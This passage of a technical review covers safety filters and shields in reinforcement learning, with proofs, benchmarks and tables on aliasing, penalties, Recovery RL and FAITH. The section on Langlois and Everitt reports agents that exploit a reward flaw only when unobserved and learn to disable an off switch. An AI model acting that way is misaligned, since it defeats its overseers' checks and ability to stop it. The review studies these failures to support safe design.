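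The standard filter minimizes only its current correction, so it can let the drone get so close to the limit that it needs a large correction. The researchers made the filter minimize its corrections over the next ten steps together, using a model of the drone to predict what the policy would propose. This reduced the swing to 3.6 cm. An earlier filter for miniature race cars penalized every abrupt change in the commands, but that method also alters safe commands.

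Chattering can endanger the machine as well as reduce reward. A filter's guarantee depends on error bounds that may be wrong for rapidly changing commands if engineers did not test such commands when they built the model.

### Which action the learner records

If the supervisor runs during training, the learner has to store either the proposed or the executed action with the reward. Suppose the supervisor caps actions at 1, the policy proposes 5, the supervisor executes 1, and the reward is 10. If the learner stores the proposal, it learns that proposing 5 earns 10, which is true only while the supervisor is running. If it stores the executed action, it learns that 1 earns 10, which is true with or without a supervisor, but it learns nothing about 5.

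Algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's own choices, need the proposal, because they adjust the probability of the action that the policy chose. If the policy proposes something above 1 in 60 percent of cases, the supervisor turns all of those proposals into exactly 1. The executed actions then have a lump of probability at a single point, where the usual formula breaks down. Gros and colleagues prove that the correct update combines the probability of the proposal with the outcome of the executed action:

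$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{proposed}} \mid s)\; A(s, a_{\text{executed}})\big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, and $A$ is the advantage, which is the return after taking an action in a state minus the policy's average return from that state.

Q-learning can store either the proposed action or the executed one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that if it stores the executed action, it eventually learns the policy that would be best without a supervisor. That policy may keep proposing actions that the supervisor blocks, which reduces its reward, but it has no incentive to evade the supervisor.

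Langlois and Everitt demonstrated the difference with an agent that could do a job in simulation or for real. In either case it could exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. A supervisor tested the policy in simulation and, if it exploited the flaw there, aborted the real job, with a penalty of 3 points. Q-learning chose the real job, tried to exploit the flaw and triggered the supervisor. An evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, learned to exploit the flaw in the real job but not in simulation. Each algorithm behaved this way in all 100 training runs.

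That supervisor inspected the whole policy, whereas most check only one action at a time. In another task, the agent could disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it. The evolution strategy learned to disable it, while Q-learning did not. Storing proposed actions would make Q-learning take interventions into account too. A designer who wants the policy to adapt to its supervisor therefore also gives it a reason to seek out states where the supervisor interferes less.

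The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A strict supervisor never lets the agent take the actions it forbids, so the estimated values of those actions may never become accurate.

### Action aliasing

If the upper limit is 1, proposals of 1.2 and 5 are both corrected to 1 and earn the same reward, so the learner gets no signal that 1.2 was much closer to being acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. When an action has several components, projection moves a forbidden proposal at right angles to the edge of the permitted set, so all forbidden proposals on the same perpendicular line end at the same point. At a corner, all proposals in a wedge-shaped region outside the set are moved to the corner itself.

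Markgraf and colleagues compare treating the supervisor as part of the environment with building it into the policy. They prove that the best policy earns the same return in both arrangements. The arrangements differ only in where the correction is counted, since in both a state leads to a proposal, the proposal to an executed action, and the executed action to a reward and a new state. The proof assumes that the set of permitted actions is convex, so each proposal has only one nearest permitted action.

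Training may still fail to find that best policy, and aliasing interferes with training differently in each arrangement. When the supervisor is part of the environment, the critic estimates the value of proposals. A perfectly accurate critic gives 1.2 and 5 the same value, so its estimates are flat above 1. Many algorithms improve a policy by shifting its proposals in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, but in this flat region no small shift raises it. If the best action is 0.8 and the policy proposes 5, the proposal can stay at 5 while the system keeps executing 1. Real critics are imperfect, and their errors can leave enough slope for learning to continue.

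When the supervisor is part of the policy, the critic rates only executed actions, so it does not have this flat region. The algorithm, however, also has to work out how the executed action responds to the proposal. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dQ}{d a_{\text{proposed}}} = \frac{d a_{\text{executed}}}{d a_{\text{proposed}}} \times \frac{dQ}{d a_{\text{executed}}}$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate. Lowering the proposal from 5 to 4.9 leaves the executed action at 1, so the middle term is zero and the training signal vanishes, however good the critic is.

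With several components, the signal vanishes only at right angles to the edge. Gros and colleagues derive a matrix $M$ that removes this part of the signal. For the robot with the overheating left motor, it is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left motor's proposal gets no signal, but the right motor's does, so the policy can still learn to lower the right motor to 1 and drive straight. Without the matrix, training would generally follow a biased estimate, because it would adjust the left motor's proposal as if adjusting it had an effect.

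Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements produce identical updates throughout training when the algorithm picks actions at random and its critic rates states instead of actions, as in A2C. Aliasing can still slow training under both arrangements.

### Penalizing interventions

The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward according to the size of the correction:

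$$r - w\,\| a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}} \|^2$$

With a weight $w$ of 1, the penalty is 0.04 for a proposal of 1.2 and 16 for a proposal of 5, so the critic's estimates again rise as proposals get closer to the limit. A fixed penalty per intervention would be the same for both proposals, though it would still favor permitted proposals over forbidden ones. Krasowski and colleagues found in their benchmark that penalizing each intervention improved training.

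In principle, the penalty need not change which executed actions are best, because proposing 1 has the same result as proposing 5 and incurs no penalty. But if random exploration adds symmetric noise to a policy that aims at 1, half of its proposals exceed the limit, so the penalty encourages it to aim lower.

When the supervisor is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not restore the missing signal, because the zero in the chain rule cancels the penalty too. Designers can instead add the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss. This pulls a forbidden proposal back to the edge of the permitted set but no further, and it does not account for corrections at later steps. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict the total future penalty, which can draw proposals further inside the permitted set if staying near the edge leads to more corrections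 later.

They tested these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering a point-like robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used A2C and TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives a single action for each state. They trained each setting seven times and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows average returns for TD3, and returns closer to zero are better. Each version with a penalty uses its best-scoring weight.

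| Task | Part of environment | Same, with penalty | Part of policy | Same, with direct penalty | Same, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a penalty, building the supervisor into the policy did much worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged to a good policy. With a penalty, at least one of the built-in versions matched or beat the penalized environment version on every task. However, the best penalty weight was chosen after the results were known, which makes all the penalized versions look better than they should, and returns varied widely between runs.

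The built-in versions also took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, because the algorithm has to differentiate through the supervisor's optimization problem. The increase was smallest for navigation, where the supervisor only has to check whether an action lies inside a simple shape. Markgraf and colleagues consider the unpenalized environment version a strong baseline, especially when a good penalty weight is hard to find.

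No single penalty weight suited every task. On the quadrotor, adding a penalty with a weight of 2 to the environment version reduced interventions from 194 to 46 per run and raised the return. On the pendulum, the policy trained without a penalty had almost never triggered the supervisor, and adding the same penalty lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5.

In the navigation task, the best permitted action is usually at the edge of the permitted set, because an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal. A penalty weight of 2 lowered the return from −34 to −48 and raised interventions from 84 per run to 97. The penalty doesn't guarantee fewer interventions, because it depends on the size of the corrections, and many small corrections can add up to a smaller total penalty than a few large ones.

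### A quadrotor trained with its filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured how much a policy gains from training with its supervisor active. A simulated quadrotor had five seconds to fly a figure eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits, so following the path perfectly would have violated those limits. The reward was higher the closer the drone stayed to the path, and the maximum return was 250.

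The researchers trained some policies with PPO and no filter, sometimes adding a penalty for violations. They trained others with a predictive filter that corrected every action, a squared penalty on the corrections, and starting states from which the filter could keep the drone safe. They trained each version five times and tested every policy with and without the filter.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Abruptness of commands (with filter) | Training steps with a violation |
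|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Filter, correction weight of 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction weight of 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction weight of 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |

When tested with the filter active, the best policy trained with it earned 7 percent more than the policy trained with no filter or penalty. Its commands were also less than half as abrupt, which indicates less chattering. But it earned only 2 percent more than the best policy trained with a violation penalty, a small difference given that returns typically varied by about 14 points. On a real drone, where the maximum return was 375, the policy trained with the filter earned 316, the one trained with a violation penalty earned 312, and the one trained with neither earned 264.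 Oh and colleagues likewise found that training under a sufficiently permissive filter did not reduce final performance.

The filter made a much larger difference to safety during training. The policy with the best violation penalty broke a limit on two-thirds of its training steps, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a machine that a violation could destroy. The filtered policies still had a few violations because the researchers softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution.

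Policies trained with both filtering and safe starting states needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200 than policies trained with neither. With all three changes, each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching that return would take roughly twice the computing time. On a real drone, fewer steps would still mean less flying and less wear.

The filter may not be the only reason for faster learning. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning and found that almost all the claimed improvements disappeared under fair conditions. A common flaw was giving easier starting states only to the safe method. The main comparison in the quadrotor study has the same imbalance, and when the researchers tested each change separately, safe starting states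 significantly improved both learning speed and final return.

### Removing or changing the supervisor

If a supervisor prevents every violation during training, training never exposes the policy to the consequences of one. Proposing 5 has always been harmless because the system executed 1 instead. With this aliasing, an unpenalized policy may settle on 5 as readily as on 1, and if someone then removes the supervisor, the system executes 5.

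Hamilton and colleagues tested for this dependence by training 880 agents with various supervisors and penalties, or with no supervisor, and evaluating them with the supervisor on and off. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the agent started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to arrive at no more than 0.2 m per second, under a speed limit that tightened as it approached. The table shows how often agents trained with PPO succeeded under one type of supervisor, which simulates a fallback policy and switches to it when necessary.

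| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with supervisor | Success without supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence on the supervisor was severe in two-dimensional docking and absent in the pendulum task. It also varied between agents that differed only in their random starting point, so one successful test without the supervisor is weak evidence about the next training run. Penalizing interventions made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Agents trained without a supervisor, but with a penalty for violations, were consistently among the best performers when tested without a supervisor. Hamilton and colleagues found a supervisor with an intervention penalty most effective where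 safety during training was essential.

Their docking penalty was only 0.001 per step of intervention, and they left the effect of larger penalties to future work. The quadrotor results provide some evidence on this. Without the filter, the return of the policy trained with a correction weight of 1 fell from 214 to 31. With a weight of 10, it stayed at 211, although individual results varied much more than with the filter. Every policy in the study still broke limits once the filter was off, including those trained with the larger weight.

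*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a policy that also chooses how long to wait before its next command, since longer waits reduce communication. Disabling the supervisor's override and its penalty shortened the average wait by 21 to 46 percent across three tasks, and control became less accurate on two of them. The test disabled both at once, so it does not show how much each one helped.

There is less evidence on changing a supervisor than on removing one. Suppose engineers raise the limit from 1 to 3. If a policy proposes 5, the supervisor now reduces the action to 3, which the policy never experienced in training. A policy that learned to propose 1 still proposes 1, even though the supervisor would allow more. Small changes may do no harm. In the quadrotor study, the filter minimized corrections over one step during training and over two steps in the tests, and the change reduced chattering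 for every policy.

Replacing the policy appears to be easier than replacing the supervisor. Zhang and colleagues kept a learned filter fixed and trained a new policy through it, with results similar to those of the original pair. The return fell when they did not train the policy through the filter. Engineers who change the supervisor may have to retrain the policy.

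## Whether supervision lowers the reward that can be reached

Oh and colleagues proved that correcting a policy during training need not lower the reward it can reach, although researchers have often assumed that it does because a blocked action might have led to something better. If the supervisor blocks only actions that could lead out of the largest safe set, the best supervised policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy. Real supervisors often block more than that, and a learning algorithm may stop short of the best policy, so supervision can still reduce reward in practice.

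### Four versions of the worry

Oh and colleagues trace the assumption to four earlier papers, which give different reasons for it. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues criticized an early predictive filter because the learning agent and the safety mechanism worked separately. They warned that this could cause chattering and lower the reward, but did not measure either effect. In their own method, one planner looks for a path toward the goal and a path back to safety, both beginning with the same action.

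Gros and colleagues showed that projection can reduce reward. They considered the size of the loss specific to each problem and did not investigate it.

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) come closest to the common worry when they argue, in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, that a shield built before training, with no information about the learner, can "unnecessarily limit exploration". Their system, REVEL, starts with a simple controller that a program has proved safe. A neural network may choose the action whenever every possible next state is inside the region covered by the proof. From time to time, REVEL builds a new simple controller that imitates the combined system, proves it safe, and uses it as the next shield.

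REVEL outperformed the same system with a fixed shield on four of ten control tasks, two of them by a wide margin. One task was to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. The fixed shield made the car slow down early, while REVEL closed the gap faster and still avoided a crash. On seven of the ten tasks, REVEL also matched or beat an ordinary learner that was penalized for violations but had no shield. Computing the new shields took 74 to 97 percent of the training time on eight tasks.

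When a shield rejects an action, the policy draws again until the shield accepts one. A common learning rule then treats the accepted action as if it had been drawn directly from the policy's probabilities. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) argue that this mismatch can produce an inferior policy even if the shield correctly identifies every safe action. They instead compute the update from the probabilities after shielding, and prove that training then reaches an optimal policy when the safety information is perfect.

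Anderson and colleagues focus on what the supervisor permits, which can lower the highest achievable return. The other three papers mainly describe ways a policy can fail to reach that return.

### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter by two properties. First, the executed action keeps every possible next state inside the largest safe set, whatever the policy proposes. Second, the filter leaves the proposed action unchanged if it would already do this.

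The policy trains with the filter as part of its environment. Oh and colleagues have the learner store its own proposal, together with the reward and next state that the executed action produced. The policy needs no information about the filter. The theorem has three parts:

1. The system never breaks a limit during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
2. An algorithm that is certain to converge in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one.
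3. If the trained policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

For example, if training stops 2 points short of the best filtered return, the complete system is at most 2 points short of the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues call this a separation of safety from performance. Engineers can design the filter for safety alone, then train the policy for reward alone.

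The idea of the proof takes three steps:

1. Run any policy through the filter. All the executed actions are safe, so the policy and filter together amount to a safe policy with the same return. The best filtered return therefore cannot be higher than the best safe return.
2. Run any safe policy through the filter. It proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged, so it earns what it would have earned without the filter. The best filtered return therefore cannot be lower than the best safe return.
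3. The two maximums are equal.

The full proof makes the same comparison in each state. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes $a$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the return from executing $a$ and then following the best safe policy. Then

$$\max_{a \in A} Q\big(s, \phi(s,a)\big) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a state offers two safe actions, worth 3 and 5, and an unsafe one that the policy would value at 9. Proposing the unsafe action is worth 3 if the filter substitutes the first safe action and 5 if it substitutes the second. The maximum is 5 either way, so the choice of substitute does not affect the best possible return, although it affects how much the policy earns while it is still learning.

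The result does not cover a filter added after training, because the policy may then keep proposing the action it values at 9.

### Testing the conditions

A perfect filter requires computing the safe set exactly, and Oh and colleagues put the practical limit for this at about six continuous state variables. Larger systems need an approximation, which may let the system break a safety limit by permitting an unsafe action, or lower the best achievable return by blocking a safe one. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for the filter in FAITH, but state that this result guarantees nothing about the deployed controller, because their learned filter is approximate.

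Some systems have no perfect filter, because an action counts as safe only if it has no chance of leading out of the safe set. If even the safe action in the earlier choice between a safe action and a risky one had a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, no action would qualify, the safe set would be empty, and the theorem would not apply. Engineers usually avoid this by assuming a maximum size for disturbances, which leaves the rarest events out of the model.

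Every training run must begin inside the safe set. The vehicle that was 0.6 m along its track and moving at 1 m/s could not stop before the limit, so no filter could have protected it from that state.

**Fixed dynamics.** The environment, the rewards and the filter must stay the same over time, and the rewards must be bounded. Brake wear violates this condition, and so does a supervisor that improves during training, such as REVEL's. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* measured the effect of changing the shield. Its shield estimates the probability of each outcome from the agent's experience and normally updates the permitted actions every 1,000 training runs. In three of five simulated tasks, updates temporarily reduced the reward because the agent in effect faced a different environment.

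More frequent updates had mixed effects. In a task where an ant had to get around a predator, the final reward averaged about 5 with updates every 1,000 runs and about −11 with updates every 250. In a task with several goals and dangerous holes, the more frequent updates raised the reward from 57 to 79.

**A learner that converges.** An algorithm's convergence proof applies in the filtered environment only if its other requirements also hold there. The classic proof for Q-learning, for example, covers a table with a separate value for each state and action. Most current systems use neural networks, which generally lack such proofs. Action aliasing can also stall a network's training.

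The theorem is consistent with the findings of Yang and colleagues and of Gros and colleagues, because it establishes how much reward a filtered policy can earn, while they identify learning rules that may fail to find a policy that earns that much.

### The cost of safety and the cost of strictness

The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, which may earn less than an unrestricted one. In the earlier example, always taking the safe action was worth 100 and always taking the risky one 125. A perfect filter blocks the risky action, so the supervised policy can earn at most 100.

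A supervisor that is stricter than necessary causes a second loss of reward. Suppose a robot receives 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. One safe route takes 10 steps and earns 90 points, and another takes 14 steps and earns 86. A 6-step shortcut runs along the edge of a loading dock, where the robot has a 1 percent chance of falling and earning nothing.

| Supervisor | Best route available | Average return |
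|---|---|---|
| None | 6-step shortcut | About 93 |
| Perfect filter | 10-step safe route | 90 |
| Over-strict filter | 14-step safe route | 86 |

Ruling out the fall lowers the highest reachable reward by about 3 points for any policy that never risks a fall. The over-strict filter lowers it by another 4 points without preventing any accident. More training cannot recover those 4 points, because the policy can never execute the 10-step route. The reasoning behind the theorem still applies to this filter, but the equality is now between the best filtered policy and the best policy that uses only permitted actions.

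A strict filter lowers the reward that can be reached only if it blocks an action the best safe policy would take. If the filter blocked the 14-step route and left the 10-step route open, the robot could still earn 90.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* includes a task that shows both kinds of loss. The agent earns rewards at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints carry a higher risk of falling in. The researchers trained agents with no shield, with a shield that used the true probabilities, and with a shield that had to learn them. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions.

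| Shield | Reward | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |
| Learned probabilities | 8.3 | About 4% |

These shields normally accept up to a 5 percent risk over the next 100 steps, so they are not perfect filters in the theorem's sense, but the comparison is still informative. The shield with the true probabilities lowered the reward by about 10 points and prevented nearly all the violations. The learned shield lowered it by almost another 12 points, with hardly any further improvement in safety.

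The learned shield was stricter because it used the highest risk in each range of estimates. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, the shield blocks the action, even if the true risk is 12 percent. The range can then stay wide, because an action that the agent never takes produces no data to narrow it. The researchers therefore let the agent choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5 percent of steps. This makes training somewhat less safe but improves the estimates.

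Too much caution can also make the final policy less safe. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early in training. Its estimates for that route became more precise, while its estimates for unexplored alternatives remained uncertain. The shield then kept the agent on the familiar route, although a safer one may have existed.

A designer can instead train the filter to interfere less. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats filtering as a separate learning problem. The filter receives a reward for keeping the system in a safe region and a penalty that grows with the size of its corrections.

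### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. It earned reward for getting closer and a bonus for arriving. In the Circle task, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall around it.

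The car's sensors supplied 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for an exact safe set. The researchers instead trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe, and built two filters from them:

- The value-based filter checks the network's estimate and calls the fallback policy if the proposed action looks unsafe.
- The rollout-based filter works like model predictive shielding. It simulates the proposed action and up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and treats a near standstill as the known safe region.

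Only the rollout-based filter can guarantee safety in the simulator, because it checks a complete escape plan instead of relying on the network's estimate.

The researchers trained the filtered policies with soft actor-critic (SAC) and compared them with two baselines, SAC without a filter and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). They trained each method from five random starting points and made the comparison after 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

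| Method | Violations in Goal | Violations in Circle | Return in Goal | Return in Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | None | Similar to SAC | Highest |
| Value-based filter | Fewer than either baseline | Fewer than either baseline | Similar to SAC | Similar to SAC |
| SAC, no filter | Second most | Most | Similar to filtered policies | Below rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most | Second most | Much lower | Very little |

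With much longer training, CPO caught up with the other methods in Goal. In Circle, it reached about the same return as SAC and the value-based filter but stayed below the rollout-based filter.

These results support the claim that filtering need not reduce the final return. They do not show that a safe agent can earn as much as an unrestricted one, because the SAC baseline also had an incentive to avoid violations. Each violation ended the run, so the agent lost all the reward it could have earned afterward. An agent that could cross the wall and continue might have earned more.

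Two other choices favored the filtered methods. The researchers tried several safety thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations. They also gave CPO a smaller network, with 64 units per layer instead of 256.

The zero violations apply only to training the task policy. Before that, the researchers had trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps, 20 times the training budget for Goal and 13 times that for Circle. Engineers can use the same filter for many tasks without repeating this training, because it works for any reward as long as the car's dynamics and the safety limits stay the same.

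A filter only removes options, so it cannot raise the highest possible return. The rollout-based filter's higher return in Circle therefore does not follow from the theorem. Most likely, the unfiltered agent had learned a policy worse than the best one available to it.

### How filtering affects learning speed

The theorem describes the end of training and gives no estimate of how long it takes to get there, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. In the earlier *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues use a deliberately cautious critic to limit the probability of failure throughout training. They prove a convergence bound that is asymptotically no worse than that of standard reinforcement learning, but learning could still be slower early on.

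The policy with the rollout-based filter learned in substantially fewer steps than any other method in Circle, but the improvement was smaller in Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because the tasks differ in how often they lead an exploring agent into danger. In Circle, the car earns more by driving faster, and the circle lies inside the wall, so an agent seeking more reward often crashes. The filter prevents those crashes, so more of the training data comes from useful driving. In Goal, the shortest path often avoids the pillars and the wall, so the filter has fewer crashes to prevent.

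This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The value-based filter also reduced crashes in Circle, yet the policy learned more slowly with it than with the rollout-based filter. A filter's accuracy may matter in addition to the number of crashes it prevents, but the experiment did not test the two separately.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found a larger benefit in a simple grid world where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a patrolling opponent. The agent gained 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 for being caught, and lost a small amount at each step. Over five training runs, the shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agents never learned to avoid the opponent and their reward stayed low.

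In a second grid, the agent could slip into lava. With a shield that allowed a risk of either 1 percent or 0.1 percent, the agent earned high reward early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

Both shields had an accurate model of the grid from the start, so the agents did not have to discover the dangers. The learned shield in the gravity task started without an accurate model and reduced reward by blocking actions it had too little data to assess. Whether a supervisor speeds up exploration therefore depends on how much it blocks unnecessarily and on how much of the agent's exploration would otherwise have ended in a violation.

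## Measured trade-offs in robot control

Researchers have measured how much reward a robot loses as its supervisor becomes stricter. In one simulated test, a walking humanoid kept 97 percent of its reward while the share of runs with a violation fell from 20 percent to 0.05 percent. When a push knocked the same robot off balance, it lost about a third of its reward under the safest supervisor.

### Recovery RL

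*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives a robot two learned policies. The task policy maximizes reward, and the recovery policy minimizes the chance of a constraint violation. A critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. If the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

The researchers first trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations, many of which they produced by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. During later training, the task policy learned from its own proposed actions, paired with the results of the executed actions. When they stored the executed actions instead of the proposed ones, the robot rarely completed its task.

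Recovery RL compares its design with five methods that put safety into the policy's objective, including a fixed penalty and a Lagrange multiplier. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each. The design scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times as high on a surgical robot that steered around obstacles using camera images. Because the score combines safety and performance, it does not measure how much success the robot gave up for each violation it avoided.

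The causes of the remaining violations differed by task. In a task where the robot had to lift a block without toppling its neighbors, more than 95 percent of violations happened while the recovery policy was in control. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy took over too late or failed to prevent the accident. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was inactive at every violation, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

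### How FAITH corrects actions

In FAITH, Zhang and colleagues at MIT and Amazon replace Recovery RL's switch with a network that adjusts the proposed action. The system has four learned parts:

- The safety critic predicts the worst future harm of an action, using the reachability equation given earlier.
- The backup actor is a fallback policy that learns which action has the lowest predicted harm. The critic needs this action for its training, and searching through every combination of commands for 29 joints would take too long.
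- The correction network receives the state and the proposed action, and outputs a change to add to that action.
- The task policy learns with PPO from the task reward alone, with no penalty for violations or corrections. It treats the correction network as part of the environment.

The first three parts learn from a large store of past experience that keeps unsafe steps, as the memory Günster and colleagues used did. The robot also follows the backup actor in some training runs, which gives the critic data on actions that the task policy would not choose. After training, the robot runs only the task policy and the correction network.

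The correction network learns to minimize

$$\|a_{\text{executed}} - a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\ Q(s, a_{\text{executed}}) + \delta\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the predicted harm, $\delta$ is a safety margin, and $\lambda$ is the weight on safety, which rises during training. If the proposed action is safe by at least the margin, both terms are zero when no correction is made.

Suppose the vehicle from the braking example is 0.45 m along its track, moving at 1 m/s toward the limit at 1 m. The policy proposes no braking for the next 0.1 seconds. The action is the fraction of full braking, and $\delta$ is zero. With $\lambda = 5$, the formula is lowest at about 26 percent braking, which is too little for the vehicle to stop in time. With $\lambda = 10$ or more, it is lowest at about 49 percent. This is the smallest correction that works, because full braking from the next step onward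 then stops the vehicle exactly at the limit.

### When every action leads to harm

At 0.6 m and 1 m/s, the vehicle will pass the limit whatever it does. The predicted harm is positive for every action, so braking harder always reduces the second term. The formula is lowest at half braking when $\lambda = 10$ and at full braking when $\lambda$ is 22 or more. Full braking keeps the overshoot to the minimum of 0.1 m.

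The same network can therefore make the smallest sufficient correction in one state and reduce harm as far as possible in another. It needs no separate test for whether safety is still possible. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predicted harm of the best correction exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

$$\frac{D^2}{\lambda}$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two actions. For the vehicle, $D$ is 1, so a weight of 100 keeps the excess within 0.01 m. The bound assumes that the network has found the exact minimum, and it covers predicted harm only. If the critic is wrong about which action is least harmful, the network will learn the wrong correction.

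### A humanoid walking near people

The main tests used a simulation of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to follow a velocity command without letting any part of its body enter a protected region, such as the space around a person. It started at rest outside the region, so it could always have stayed safe by standing still.

Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with an unfiltered walking policy and with a simpler barrier filter that adjusted the velocity command given to that policy. The barrier filter treats the robot as a body that can change velocity instantly. Its gain is the slope $k$ from the earlier barrier example. At a gain of zero, the filter does not allow the robot to move closer to the region, and a higher gain makes the filter less strict. Each row of the table covers 4,096 runs.

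| Supervisor | Safe runs | Runs with a violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2 | 2,094 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2 | 2,182 |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 99.71% | 12 | 2,362 |
| Barrier filter, gain 5 | 94.80% | 213 | 2,373 |
| None | 80.37% | 804 | 2,428 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2 | 2,365 |

The barrier filter's rows form a trade-off curve that bends sharply at a gain of 1. Raising the gain from 0 to 1 adds 268 points of return and 10 violations. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 11 points but 201 violations. Removing the filter adds another 55 points and 591 violations. A designer has little reason to go past the bend unless violations do very little harm.

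FAITH does better than this curve. It is as safe as the two strictest barrier settings, and its return is at least 183 points higher. Its advantage over the barrier filter with a gain of 1 is much smaller. It has ten fewer violations in 4,096 runs, and the 3-point difference in return is within the sampling error of about 5 points for each average.

The comparison also favors FAITH because its task policy trained with its filter active, while the barrier filter corrected a policy that had trained without a filter. Some of FAITH's advantage may come from this training rather than from better corrections.

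### A humanoid pushed off balance

In a harder version of the test, every run began with a push to the robot, so staying upright could now require a step into the protected region.

| Supervisor | Safe runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| Barrier filter, gain 5 | 60.11% | 115.5 |
| FAITH | 85.45% | 80.0 |

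The strictest barrier filter made another 63 percent of runs safe but lowered the return by 6 percent. FAITH made less than a further 1 percent of runs safe, and its return was 31 percent lower than the barrier filter's. Loosening the barrier filter hardly raised the return in this test.

FAITH's return was low because the robot had learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected region. Zhang and colleagues count entering the region, but not falling, as a violation because they define safety as protecting people. This choice makes sense if the region contains a person. If it contains a shelf, the robot's owner might prefer the barrier filter, which allows slightly more violations but preserves much more of the return.

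In some runs, the robot entered the region under every method. Its deepest intrusion in these runs was on average 40 percent shallower with FAITH than without a filter, and 7 percent shallower than with the best barrier setting. Depth varied so much between runs that the 7 percent difference is weak evidence of an advantage.

### Penalties and multipliers

Zhang and colleagues tested penalty and multiplier methods on two simpler systems. They left these methods out of the humanoid tests because of poor performance there, but they give no figures for it.

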